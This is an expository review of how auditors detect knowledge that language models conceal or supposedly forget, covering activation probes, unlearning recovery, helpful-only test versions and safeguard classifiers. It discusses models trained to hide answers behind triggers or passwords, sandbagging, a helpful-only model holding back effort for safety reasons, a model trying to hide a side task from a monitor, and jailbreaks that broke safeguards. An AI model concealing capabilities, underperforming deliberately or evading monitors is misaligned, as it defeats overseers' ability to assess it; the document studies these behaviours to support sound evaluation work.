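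A probe can also seem to find knowledge that the model lacks, because it may simply learn the answers in its own training examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a check that gives each word a random label. A model can't have learned labels that somebody has just made up, so a probe can predict them only by memorising. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the resulting measure as

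selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that scores 85 per cent on the real task and 80 per cent on the control probably owes much of its accuracy to memorisation. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a failed linear probe shows only that the probe could not find the property where the researchers looked.

*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers published all the training text, so the researchers could check what the models had been trained on. On facts about people and things that appeared only once in that text, probes scored 84 per cent, while the models answered 54 per cent of the questions correctly. On events that happened after the models' release, probes scored between 51 and 64 per cent, depending on the model and the source of the questions. The researchers kept only those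 later questions that every model failed in repeated attempts, which may exaggerate the gap between the two sets of probe scores. Still, the scores did depend on whether the facts had appeared in training.

### A test from criminal investigation

Dingeto's probe adapts the Concealed Information Test, which psychologists developed for questioning suspects. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* (Ben-Shakhar, 2012) explains how it works. Suppose the police know that a thief took a gold watch and have kept this detail secret. An examiner asks the suspect whether the stolen item was a diamond ring, a gold watch or a necklace, among other items, and records physical reactions such as sweating. The thief tends to react more strongly to the watch, whatever he says aloud, while an innocent person has no reason to. With five items per question, an innocent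 person would react most strongly to the right item on four questions in a row only about once in 625 tests.

The test detects recognition, not lying, so it can wrongly implicate an innocent suspect who has heard the secret. Suspects can also learn to control their reactions. In an early experiment by the psychologist David Lykken, which used a staged crime, the test flagged 88 per cent of the guilty participants and none of the innocent ones.

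Dingeto applies the same idea to multiple-choice questions. The right answer takes the place of the watch, the wrong options take the place of the other items, and activations replace the physical reactions. The auditor starts with questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each one, the auditor records the activations at the last token of every option, then computes the item-contrast direction:

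w = average over known questions of [x(right option) − average x(wrong options)],

where x stands for the activations at one chosen layer. On a new question, each option j gets the score

r(j) = x(j) · w,

and the option with the highest score is the one the probe takes the model to recognise.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the known questions give w = (2, 1). The auditor now asks for the capital of Australia, and the model answers "Sydney".

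| Option | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | (1, 1) | 2×1 + 1×1 = 3 |
| Canberra | (3, 1) | 2×3 + 1×1 = 7 |
| Melbourne | (1, 0) | 2×1 + 1×0 = 2 |
| Perth | (0, 2) | 2×0 + 1×2 = 2 |

The probe picks Canberra, so the model appears to recognise the right answer even though it gave a wrong one. If the model had never learned the capital, Canberra would get the highest of the four scores only by chance. The probes on censored Chinese models could flag a reply as false, but this one also identifies the answer the model withheld.

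Computing the direction takes very little data. Ten known questions were enough for the probe to identify 82 per cent of the hidden answers in Gemma 2, a nine-billion-parameter Google model. A direction computed from general-knowledge questions also reached 80 per cent on WMDP, so an auditor can set up the probe with harmless material. The choice of layer matters much more than the data. In Gemma 2 the reading was best at layer 24 of 43. In the earliest layers it fell to the same level as for questions the model couldn't answer, so an auditor who looked only there would have missed the hidden knowledge.

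### What the probe found

Dingeto first told eight models from five families to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The probe identified the right answer in 70 to 87 per cent of cases, compared with 28 to 40 per cent for questions the models couldn't answer. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The table adds results for models whose training made them hide or lose answers. It shows the share of questions for which the probe picked the right option, on a scale from 0 to 1.

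| Model | Recognition | Level for unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, trained to answer wrongly unless it sees a trigger | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2, trained to imitate a weaker model | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 2, password-locked | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma 2, circuit-broken | 0.90 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma 2, after RMU (0.85 before) | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5, after RMU (0.85 before) | 0.36 | 0.35 |
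| Qwen2.5, after NPO (0.85 before) | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Two checks make the high readings more convincing. With only two options, a probe can find the right answer by detecting which one the model is about to give and choosing the other. One such probe scored 98.5 per cent, but dropped to chance when Dingeto trained it on honest answers and tested it on concealed ones. The item-contrast probe passed the same test. Dingeto also added the direction to the activations of a wrong option, and Gemma 2 then chose that option 19 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for random directions. The model therefore uses this signal to some extent when it answers.

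The low readings after RMU are harder to interpret. The uncertainty range for Gemma 2 runs from 0.30 to 0.49. Measured as a share of the original margin over unknown questions, the central estimate is

(0.39 − 0.35) ÷ (0.85 − 0.35) = 8 per cent,

but the top of the range would leave 28 per cent. In Zephyr the reading fell from 0.91 to only 0.46 after RMU and 0.51 after NPO, which suggests that a good deal of recognition remained.

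Dingeto also applied RMU to cybersecurity alone. The reading fell to 0.34 on cybersecurity, but also from 0.91 to 0.68 on biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 on chemistry. Dingeto takes the larger drop on cybersecurity as a sign that the probe tracks what the unlearning removed. But the unlearning wasn't meant to affect the other two subjects, so some of the drop on cybersecurity could come from general damage.

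### Detecting concealment when the answer is unknown

The test so far requires someone to know which option is right. For cases where nobody does, Dingeto built a detector that compares the option the model seems to recognise with the one it gives:

D = highest score among the options − score of the model's own answer.

In the Australian example, D is 7 − 3 = 4. A large D suggests that the model recognises one answer and gives another. A model that doesn't know the answer shouldn't recognise any option strongly, so D should be small.

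The detector's direction comes from a copy of the model saved before the developer trained it to conceal or forget. The auditor therefore needs that earlier copy, which an outsider with only the released model doesn't have.

The next table compares this detector with methods that use only the model's output. Each figure is the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen concealed answer higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. Guessing would give 0.5.

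| Model | Internal detector | Wording of the options only | Output probabilities | Internal and output combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer wrongly without a trigger | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.65 | not reported |
| Password-locked | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Circuit-broken | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The internal detector's advantage is modest, and it disappears on the circuit-broken model. The two models in the lower rows gave their wrong answers with low confidence, which is visible in the output probabilities. An auditor who can see those probabilities could detect much of the concealment without seeing the activations.

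Internal access helps more when a model is confident in its false answers. In a separate test on Gemma 2, detection from output probabilities fell from 0.99 to 0.68 as the false answers became more confident, while the internal detector stayed near 0.95. That test compared concealed answers with honest ones, which is easier than telling concealment from ignorance.

The probe can also work without a list of options if the auditor first collects several answers from the model and uses those as the options. On trivia questions for which an honest model had produced both a right and a wrong answer, the probe picked the right one 71 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent by chance. If the model never produces the right answer, the auditor has to add it by hand, as Gekhman and colleagues did in their work on hidden knowledge.

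### Stronger decoders read more

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, used a much more powerful reading method. For each layer of an unlearned model, they trained a new version of the model's last step, called a decoder, to write out the forgotten answer from that layer's activations. They trained each decoder on 80 per cent of the questions in the forget set and tested it on the other 20 per cent.

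One question, based on a news article, asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After NPO, a Llama 2 model answered 2004, but a decoder at a late layer gave the correct year, 2005. The same pattern appeared with questions about invented authors and with WMDP biology questions rewritten without answer options. On the ordinary multiple-choice version, RMU appeared to remove the most knowledge, with 31.2 per cent of answers correct, compared with 41.6 for SimNPO and 42.5 for NPO. Yet the decoders recovered more from the RMU model than from the other two.

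Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that activations can hold information which never affects the output. The last step gives every token a score and converts the scores to probabilities. Adding 5 to all the scores changes none of the probabilities. If moving the activations in some direction raises every score equally, a fact stored along that direction is invisible in the model's answers but available to a new decoder. In symbols, the information that reaches the output is at most

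ε² × variance of the stored signal,

where ε measures how unequally the scores change. It is zero when they all change by the same amount, however much the activations contain. The proof shows that this kind of hiding is possible, not that unlearned models do it.

The decoders' success is weaker evidence of stored knowledge than it appears. Each decoder for Zephyr has about 131 million parameters, compared with about 4,000 for Dingeto's direction, so the decoder has far more capacity to learn answers itself. The test on invented authors used 400 questions about 20 people. If the researchers split the questions at random into training and test sets, the decoder trained on about 16 questions per author and could have learned details that helped it answer the other four. Running the same decoder on a model that never learned about the invented authors would show how well it can answer without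 stored knowledge. Reisizadeh and colleagues compared the unlearned models with the original but not with such a model.

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) builds in that control. It runs the original model but replaces its activations at one layer with those of a model that never saw the facts, then measures how much the right answer loses probability. It repeats this with the unlearned model's activations. The degree of erasure at that layer is

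erasure = drop with the unlearned model ÷ drop with the never-trained model,

limited to values between 0 and 1. If the never-trained model's activations cause a drop of 4 and the unlearned model's cause a drop of 1, the erasure is 0.25, so most of the knowledge is still readable. The final score averages over layers and gives more weight to those where the never-trained model causes a larger drop. The method doesn't train a decoder, so no decoder can memorise the answers. But a model that fills its activations with noise might score close to 1 even if its weights still held the facts.

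### The shape of the activations

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, looked for knowledge of a whole subject, such as Harry Potter, without reading individual answers. They ran each question twice, once as written and once with the identifying names replaced, and subtracted the activations:

Δv = h(question with the real name) − h(question with a substitute name).

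The subtraction cancels much of the wording's effect. The differences from many questions should point in a similar direction if the model knows the subject and scatter if it doesn't. In all ten models tested, the differences for Harry Potter clustered and those for TOFU's invented authors scattered, with a very wide gap between the two.

Part of that gap may come from the range of the questions rather than from knowledge. The Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while the 100 TOFU questions must have covered at least five authors, because TOFU has only 20 questions per author. The differences for the TOFU questions might scatter even in a model that knew every author well.

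Peleg and colleagues then applied five unlearning methods to three models and tried to recover the forgotten subjects. An unlearned Llama 3 model scored zero on the output test, but its activations were arranged almost as they were before unlearning. RMU changed the arrangement more but did not eliminate the pattern. More scattered activations correlated with less recovery when the attacker put examples in the prompt (−0.51). By related measures, scatter correlated with more recovery when the attacker searched for a prompt automatically (+0.45) or altered the activations (+0.48).

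Because the relationship changes direction, an auditor can't treat scatter in general as a sign of safety. The correlations are also moderate, and the first correlation is based on very small differences, since the examples in the prompt recovered hardly anything from any of the models.

### Several readings of the same model

Differences between models explain only some of the disagreement, because four of the research teams tested Zephyr after RMU on WMDP biology questions, and some of them probably used the same published copy. Peleg and colleagues used other models and harmless fiction. Dingeto's clearest result comes from a single RMU run on Gemma 2, and nobody has reported trying to reverse that run's effects by fine-tuning.

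| Source | Method | Original model | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | Ordinary answers | 64.4% | 29.9% |
| Łucki and colleagues | Model's own last step applied early, best layer | 66.2% | 31.8% |
| Jang and colleagues | Linear probes | Answers readable | Nothing meaningful |
| Dingeto | Item-contrast direction | 91% | 46% |
| Reisizadeh and colleagues | Trained decoders | No percentage reported | More recovered than after NPO or SimNPO |
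| Łucki and colleagues | Fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set | Not applicable | 61.6% |
| Łucki and colleagues | Removing one direction per layer | Not applicable | 64.7% |

The scores aren't exactly comparable, because Dingeto's figures cover only questions that the original model answered correctly in every order of the options, and the decoders had to write out their answers. Even so, simple readings found little or only part of the knowledge, while Łucki and colleagues recovered nearly all of it with ten unrelated examples or a change to the activations.

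These results also conflict with Dingeto's distinction between concealment and erasure, which depends on whether a prompt can bring the knowledge back. Łucki and colleagues' prompt opening raised the unlearned Zephyr to 53.9 per cent. By that standard much of the model's knowledge was concealed, yet the probe's reading had fallen by about half.

### Why a probe can miss knowledge that retraining recovers

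*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from 2024, examined Zephyr's activations after RMU training. On hazardous questions, the activations suddenly become much larger from layer 8 onwards, because RMU has taught the model to add a large random vector to them.

Adding the random vector probably prevents a probe from detecting knowledge by stopping the model from recognising the answer. Each layer rescales its input to a standard size. If the random vector is 50 times larger than everything else, the content of the question shrinks to about a fiftieth of its normal strength. The later layers then can't compare "Canberra" with what they store about Australia, so the probe has no sign of recognition to detect. The loss of this comparison matters because adding the same vector to all four options wouldn't change their ranking on its own.

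Fine-tuning can reverse this without teaching the model any facts, because it only has to stop the model from adding the vector. In the note, removing the vector directly recovered about 71 per cent of the lost biology score and 45 per cent of the lost cybersecurity score. The note tentatively attributed the rest to deeper unlearning. Łucki and colleagues later recovered the full biology score by allowing a different direction at each layer, so the supposedly deeper part was also reversible.

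*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes an especially clean test. Fine-tuning an RMU version of Llama 3 on school mathematics problems, which contain no biology, raised the model's WMDP biology score from 28.1 to 69.5 per cent, compared with 73.2 per cent for the original model. However, a score can overstate how much knowledge returns. After removing the vector, the author read a small sample of the newly correct answers and found that the written reasoning supported the chosen option in only 40 per cent of them, compared with 63 per cent of answers that had been correct all along. The model had evidently kept much of the knowledge but was still worse at using it in writing.

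Another approach runs the unlearned model with activations copied from the original model. *Representational Inertia* (2026) reports that this restored the missing answers in every model tested. The copied activations may contain the answers, so this result could be misleading. A control that used only the unlearned model still recovered part of the loss, and only that part is good evidence of what the unlearned weights contain.

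Circuit breaking and RMU both disrupt activations, and fine-tuning has undone both in other models. Yet Dingeto's probe read 90 per cent of the answers after circuit breaking and only 39 per cent after RMU on Gemma 2. The probe's result therefore depends on how and where the training disrupts the calculation, as well as on what the model stores.

### What an auditor can conclude from a reading

A positive reading is evidence that a model has the knowledge if the auditor has ruled out clues in the wording and memorisation by the probe. A single correct reading is weak evidence, because Dingeto's probe also picked the right option for about a third of the questions that models couldn't answer. At that rate, the probe would rarely pick more than 45 right options out of 100 by luck, so picking 60 would be strong evidence of knowledge.

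An internal reading that is no better for a fact than for facts the model never knew doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent. Ye and colleagues' framework goes too far in treating a low internal score on a fact from the training data as confirmation that the weights have lost it. Dingeto is more careful, noting that the probe can read only intact activations and can't distinguish a fact that unlearning erased from one the model never had.

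Results from the human test show how unequal the two kinds of evidence can be. Ben-Shakhar describes two studies of Israeli police cases. In one, the test wrongly implicated 2 per cent of innocent suspects and missed 42 per cent of guilty ones. Suppose a probe had the same error rates, and an auditor initially thought it equally likely that a model did or didn't know a subject. The probability that it did would become

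after a positive reading: 0.58 ÷ (0.58 + 0.02) = 97 per cent,

after a silent reading: 0.42 ÷ (0.42 + 0.98) = 30 per cent.

The other study had error rates of 5 and 20 per cent, which would give 94 and 17 per cent. Examiners in both studies asked each suspect about two questions, fewer than researchers recommend, so the test can probably do better. But a probe could do much worse on a model trained with a method like RMU, where silence is common even though the knowledge remains.

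When a probe finds no sign of the knowledge, an auditor can make that result more informative by checking that the same probe works on harmless subjects in the same model. In one of Dingeto's RMU analyses, a control reading of 0.75 showed that the method was working. This check rules out a broken probe, but not a disruption that affects only the forbidden subject. To rule that out, the auditor needs to change what the model computes, by removing suspicious directions or fine-tuning on unrelated material. Feng and colleagues add that a successful test may depend on knowing which unlearning method the developer used, so the auditor should ask the developer which one it was before choosing a test.

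### When developers train on the audit signal

Dingeto also found that a model trained against the probe can defeat it while keeping the hidden ability. A developer who uses a probe's readings in training therefore can't present a low reading as independent evidence that the knowledge is gone. The same problem can arise by accident, for example if a developer makes many candidate models and releases the one with the lowest reading. Developers should keep some of their tests out of training and model selection, and tell auditors which signals they used.

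Reisizadeh and colleagues' unlearning method uses decoder readings in training. On questions about invented authors, it scored 13.0, lower than NPO's 18.6, but after the researchers retrained both models on some of the forgotten material, both scored 20.4. On the news articles, their method kept an advantage after retraining, scoring 45.3 against NPO's 50.1. An auditor who had seen only the scores from before retraining could not have predicted which advantage would last.

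## Which version of the model the auditor is given

Auditors can use prefilling, fine-tuning and probes to get around a model's training to withhold knowledge. A developer can spare them much of that work by providing a version of the model that doesn't withhold what it knows.

### Results with and without safeguards

When Bowen and colleagues called in 2025 for test results from before and after a company adds its safeguards, they argued that the two results together support decisions that neither supports alone. The combinations lead to different advice:

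| | Released version refuses dangerous requests | Released version often complies |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities absent without safeguards | Probably safe to release, even with public weights | May be safe now, but the company needs better safeguards for its next model |
| Dangerous capabilities present without safeguards | May be safe behind the company's interface, but not with public weights | Not safe to release in any form yet |

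If an auditor tests only the released version and it consistently refuses, the auditor can't tell which row the model belongs in, and so can't advise on whether to publish the weights.

Bowen and colleagues tried the scheme on four commercial models. They estimated each model's knowledge from its score on WMDP's multiple-choice chemistry questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 got 70 to 75 per cent right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45 per cent. The researchers then turned the questions into open requests and kept the 39 that a filtering program rated unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about half of these, and the other three models with 10 to 15 per cent. An auditor who looked only at refusals would have grouped o1 with Claude and Gemini, although it knew about as much chemistry as GPT-4o. With only 39 requests, each one changes a model's compliance rate by about two and a half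 percentage points, so only the large gap between GPT-4o and the other models is informative.

Even with both results, someone has to decide how much knowledge is too much. Both OpenAI models exceed a limit of 60 per cent on the chemistry questions, but none of the four models exceeds a limit of 80 per cent.

Few companies at the time published results for both the released model and a version that refused less. OpenAI came closest, with a detailed comparison in its report on o1. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but didn't make clear how often they still refused, and gave no results for the released versions. Google reported only on the released Gemini 1.5, while its cloud service let customers fine-tune the model on unrestricted data. Meta publicly described its chemical and biological tests on Llama 3.1 in a single sentence, without identifying the version tested.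 In Meta's cybersecurity tests, models described as having no guardrails still refused requests. An auditor given a model with such a label should therefore measure how often it refuses before relying on any other score.

### One set of weights, two products

Anthropic now releases its most capable models in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes the models' tests and safeguards, explains that the two have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted partners can use Mythos, for which Anthropic lifts the safeguards in the relevant fields.

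Fable's additional safeguards are classifiers that detect certain subjects, including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. In cybersecurity, a probe reads the model's activations in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second language model, which helps decide whether to block it. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Customers who connect their own software get a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen automatic fallback to another model.

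This part of the withholding happens outside the model's weights, so the developer can switch it off for an auditor. The auditor then doesn't have to wonder whether fine-tuning revealed knowledge the model already had or taught it something new.

The version an auditor is given can greatly change the result. In one cybersecurity test, Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. In another, which asks for a working attack on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4 per cent of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8 per cent. Fable falls back to Opus 4.8 on such tasks, so Anthropic considers the two models' performance nearly identical and publishes no separate cybersecurity scores for Fable. An auditor who had only Fable might report a success rate of about 9 per cent for weights that can reach 88 per cent.

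Mythos isn't a helpful-only model, however, because it has had refusal training. In a general test without any special instructions, it gave harmless replies to 97.1 per cent of harmful requests, while Fable did so for 96.9 per cent. So an auditor who wants to know what the weights contain may need to get past refusals in Mythos too, at least on subjects it was trained to refuse.

Anthropic kept the two forms, Fable and Mythos, for version 5.1 in September and, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for version 5.2 in November. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. But what Fable blocks can change between versions, so an auditor can't assume that a subject blocked in one version is still blocked in the next. For example, Anthropic's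 *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 notes that Fable now allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

### Which tests used a helpful-only model

The June card is unusually specific about versions. The table summarises the main tests of Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

| Test | Version used |
|---|---|
| Attempts by experts to get help with biological or chemical weapons | Mostly an earlier helpful-only snapshot |
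| Automated tests on known biological threats | Earlier helpful-only snapshot |
| Automated tests on predicting and designing new biological sequences | Final Mythos 5 |
| Cybersecurity skills | Mythos 5 with safeguards off |
| Automated AI research tasks | Mythos 5 |
| Replies to harmful requests | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| Strength of the cybersecurity safeguards | Fable 5, or Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards |

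Anthropic used the helpful-only version for tests where refusals would have lowered the score. The sequence-design tasks don't look dangerous, so the final model didn't refuse them and Anthropic could test it directly. This split is sensible because testing the final model avoids any doubt about whether the helpful-only version is equally capable.

That doubt is reasonable, because Anthropic says it has "trained away" the harmlessness of its helpful-only versions, and further training can damage a model. An auditor could check for damage using Bowen and colleagues' definition, which requires a version without safeguards to do at least about as well as the released one on subjects where neither refuses. If a helpful-only model matched the released one on ordinary biology but scored low on hazardous biology, damage would be a poor explanation for the low score. Anthropic did not directly compare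 the two versions of Mythos 5, though it expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar.

Some evidence supports that expectation. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models to be helpful-only, and the models refused far less while keeping their accuracy on the chemistry questions. But a model can recall facts as well as before and still get worse at planning a long project or judging its own mistakes, and those skills matter more than recall in the expert trials.

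The Mythos 5.1 card gives a reason to worry that the helpful-only version is weaker than the ordinary model. Experts who worked with a helpful-only snapshot found that it made errors of scale, presented guesses as figures and was too optimistic about its plans. Anthropic saw some of these faults in the ordinary Mythos 5.1 too, but thinks they may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version, and is looking for remedies. Biology experts who had tested both generations rated 5.1 no higher than Mythos 5, and some rated it lower, although Anthropic considers 5.1 the more capable model overall. A weakened helpful-only version could explain these ratings, but so could the small number of experts, who didn't always agree. For example, two chemists rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it zero.

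The 5.1 card also contradicts itself about which version was tested. One passage says that all the tests in the chapter on catastrophic risks used the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. A later passage in that chapter says that the expert trials and the automated tests on known biological threats used an earlier helpful-only snapshot, at least for several of the scores. The later passage is probably right, because it is more detailed and gives a reason. But a reader who believed the first would assume that the experts had judged the released weights.

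### A helpful-only model can still hold back

Training away refusals doesn't necessarily remove every inclination to refuse. For Mythos 5, Anthropic looked for signs of holding back in 2,440 records of dangerous-capability tests, 1,700 of them from the helpful-only model's work on biology. Another Claude model scored each record, and a researcher read the nine it marked as suspicious. In six, the helpful-only model considered refusing and then did the task. In two, its written reasoning showed that it intended, for safety reasons, not to try too hard at one part of the task. The ninth was unrelated to refusal.

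Eight cases in 1,700 is less than 0.5%. Anthropic concludes that the effect on its results was probably small, and that the model's work in these cases wasn't clearly worse than usual. This seems fair for the cases Anthropic found, but the method can only find hesitation that is explicit in the model's text and that the scoring model detects, so the true number could be higher.

Anthropic also ran about 1,450 automated investigations of the helpful-only model's general behaviour. Like the ordinary version, it seldom did anything harmful on its own initiative. The clearest change was that it often wrote that helping with a harmful request would be wrong, and then helped. This fits the research on activations in which models register harm separately from the decision to refuse. Although reluctance normally suggests that a model is about to refuse, an auditor can't reliably use it to judge how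 much effort a helpful-only model has made.

Auditors need good elicitation even when they are given a version without safeguards. In one experiment, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to complete a forbidden side task without a monitoring program noticing. It almost never succeeded, because it kept mentioning the task in reasoning that the monitor could read. A better prompt raised its success rate to 9.2 per cent. Fine-tuning helped less, and made the model decline the side task more often. The near-zero result was an underestimate even though no external filter was in place.

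When Anthropic reports results for both versions, it is easier to tell whether a model can't do a task or just refuses to. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic tested the ability to run an online influence campaign. The fully trained model refused, so its result alone would not have shown whether it had the skill. The helpful-only version tried but stayed well below the level needed to run a campaign by itself, which gave Anthropic evidence that the model lacked the ability. On a comparable test in September, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range Anthropic associates with higher risk. The company called that result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets.

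### What outside evaluators receive

According to Anthropic's cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, outside evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. This doesn't guarantee every evaluator a helpful-only model, but it is a marked change from 2025, when Bowen and colleagues found that independent testers worked mainly with safeguarded versions.

The evaluations of Mythos 5 show how the version an auditor receives can depend on what it is testing. A panel from the consulting firm Deloitte examined the model's help with biological threats in trials that generally used the helpful-only snapshot. The UK AI Security Institute received early checkpoints of Mythos 5 to measure its cybersecurity skills, and separately received the launch version of Fable 5's safeguards to try to break them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested a pre-release snapshot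 of Mythos 5 on 38 difficult software tasks.

Access to the right version of a model isn't always enough for an auditor to determine what it can do, as METR found. The model did so well that METR couldn't use the tasks to set an upper limit on its ability. METR judged that the model was unlikely to automate large research projects fully and reliably, but wanted more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic before it would be confident. Its conclusion depended partly on evidence that Anthropic chose to share.

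An evaluator testing safeguards, unlike one testing knowledge, has to rule out lack of ability as the reason a protected model fails a task. Anthropic therefore chose cybersecurity tasks that two earlier models could usually complete. A helpful-only Opus 4.7 acted as an automated attacker. It got Opus 4.7 with its normal safeguards to complete 73 per cent of the tasks, Opus 4.8 to complete 57 per cent and Fable 5 to complete 5 per cent. Fable's low figure must come mostly from its safeguards, since its underlying model is more capable than either Opus model.

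Human attackers got somewhat further. Within a few hours, the UK institute found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single forbidden questions. After about two more days, the institute could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of a harmful task, but not reliably to finish a long one. It was still working on this when Anthropic released the model. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts against similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, and only two succeeded, each on a single task. But the competitors couldn't automate their attacks through a programming interface or rewind a conversation after being blocked, so a determined attacker who could do both might do better.

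### When a filter replies in the model's place

Evaluators who don't have a special agreement with the developer get the filtered product. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) recounts that users in July thought Fable 5 had become less intelligent. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking group took a day to establish that the weights hadn't changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. This is one blogger's account, but Anthropic's design would lead to the same error in a test that didn't record which model had replied.

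Filters also affect tests on harmless subjects. paddo reports that in Anthropic's table for version 5.1, Fable scored 5.1 points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, because the cybersecurity safeguards interrupted unrelated tasks. In biology, too, a provider's filters often stop legitimate research tasks before the model begins to reason about them, so a refusal doesn't necessarily mean that the request was dangerous.

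An auditor can limit how much a filter distorts the results by counting blocked questions separately. Suppose a filter blocks 60 of 100 questions about French geography and the model answers 30 of the other 40 correctly. Treating blocks as errors gives a score of 30 per cent, and leaving them out gives 75. Neither score measures the model's knowledge of all 100, because the filter may have blocked the hardest questions or the easiest. The auditor can conclude only that the model would have answered between 30 and 90 correctly without the filter. Asking the same questions with the filter off gives a single score instead of a range.

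### What each method leaves to test against

The developer can't simply switch off other kinds of withholding. The auditor may still get a version for comparison, but it provides weaker evidence about the released weights.

| Method | Version without the withholding | What a test of that version shows |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier outside the weights | The same weights with the classifier off | What the released weights can do |
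| Refusal training | A helpful-only model | What the released model probably knows |
| Unlearning | A copy saved before unlearning | What the model used to know |
| Gradient masking | The model before the developer deletes the reserved units | What it knew before the deletion |
| Data filtering | None, unless the developer trains a second model | What a similar model learns from unfiltered text |

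The same pair of scores can therefore mean different things, depending on how the developer made the model withhold knowledge. Suppose the version without withholding names 90 of 100 capitals, and an auditor's best attack gets 40 from the released model. After refusal training, the released weights probably still hold most of the other 50, and the auditor should plan for a misuser who gets close to 90. After unlearning, those 50 may be gone or the attack may have failed to reach them, and the copy from before unlearning can't show which. After filtering, the score of 90 comes from a second model trained on the unfiltered text. It shows how much that text teaches, but gives no reason to think that the filtered model holds more capitals than the attack extracted.

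A low score from the unrestricted version is easier to use. If a copy of the model from before unlearning can't help with a dangerous task, the unlearned model probably can't either, so the auditor may not need to determine how thorough the unlearning was. The same holds for a helpful-only model, provided the training that removed its refusals didn't weaken it.

The earlier copy is also useful as a baseline, as it was for Deeb and Roger's recovery rate and Dingeto's probe, but it can't replace an oracle model. A developer who filters has a released model that is already close to an oracle, but lacks a version that knows the subject. Gradient masking produces both a knowledgeable model and a reduced one in a single training run, so the auditor can compare them with little extra compute. The auditor still has to test the reduced model for any knowledge that leaked outside the deleted units.

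### The cost and danger of keeping such a version

To provide a comparison model without refusal training, the developer needs only to repeat or adjust some of the post-training. For unlearning or deletion, it needs to do little more than store a copy from beforehand. Filtering requires much more compute, because the comparison model needs its own pre-training run. O'Brien and colleagues did this for models with 6.9 billion parameters. A company could likewise train two small models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, and measure the filter's effect. This would test the filter, but might not show much about what a much larger model could infer from the text that remains.

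Any version without safeguards is also a target for theft. Bowen and colleagues warn that a thief or dishonest employee who obtained one would bypass every protection in the released product, and that making one outside the normal training process may create new security risks. They think strict security and restricted access can manage these risks. However, in its assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic says it believes that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unprotected biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights.

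The danger added by the extra version again depends on the method. Fable's weights already contain everything that Mythos knows, so a thief who took them would only have to remove the refusal training, which usually takes little fine-tuning. A stored helpful-only copy saves the thief that step. A released model trained on filtered data has no dangerous knowledge to steal, but training an unfiltered twin for the auditor would create a model that does. A rule requiring an unrestricted version of every model could therefore make the most careful developer take the largest new risk.

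Developers can reduce the risk by letting auditors use an unrestricted model without giving them its weights. METR, for example, tested Mythos 5 through Anthropic's API. Auditors with this kind of access normally can't use probes or fine-tuning unless the company offers them as a service or runs them on the auditor's behalf. Deleting the unrestricted version after the audit would reduce the risk further, but then no one could test it later with improved techniques.

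### Access that a misuser doesn't have

Unequal access also resolves much of the symmetry argument, which holds that an auditor can recover knowledge only where a misuser could too. For a closed model, a useful way to put the difference is

protection from withholding = best score with the auditor's access − best score with the public's access.

An auditor can score high at finding out what a model's weights contain while the public scores low, because the company gives the auditor access that no one else has. The UK institute measured Mythos 5's skills with the filters off, which didn't weaken Fable's filters. Similarly, when Anthropic's own investigators tested whether Mythos 5 could keep a password secret, they wrote the beginning of some of its replies, which the company's public interface doesn't allow for recent models.

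The gap in access can shrink without anyone publishing the weights. A jailbreak raises the public's score, and so does a service that lets customers fine-tune a model freely, as Google's did with Gemini 1.5. Companies can also give trusted customers more access. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic invites security teams to apply for the model's advanced cybersecurity capabilities, and it gives vetted organisations access through its verification programs. An independent evaluator might qualify and so avoid some of the filters without a special audit agreement. But the company decides who is accepted, and a dishonest person inside an approved organisation would have the same access as their colleagues.

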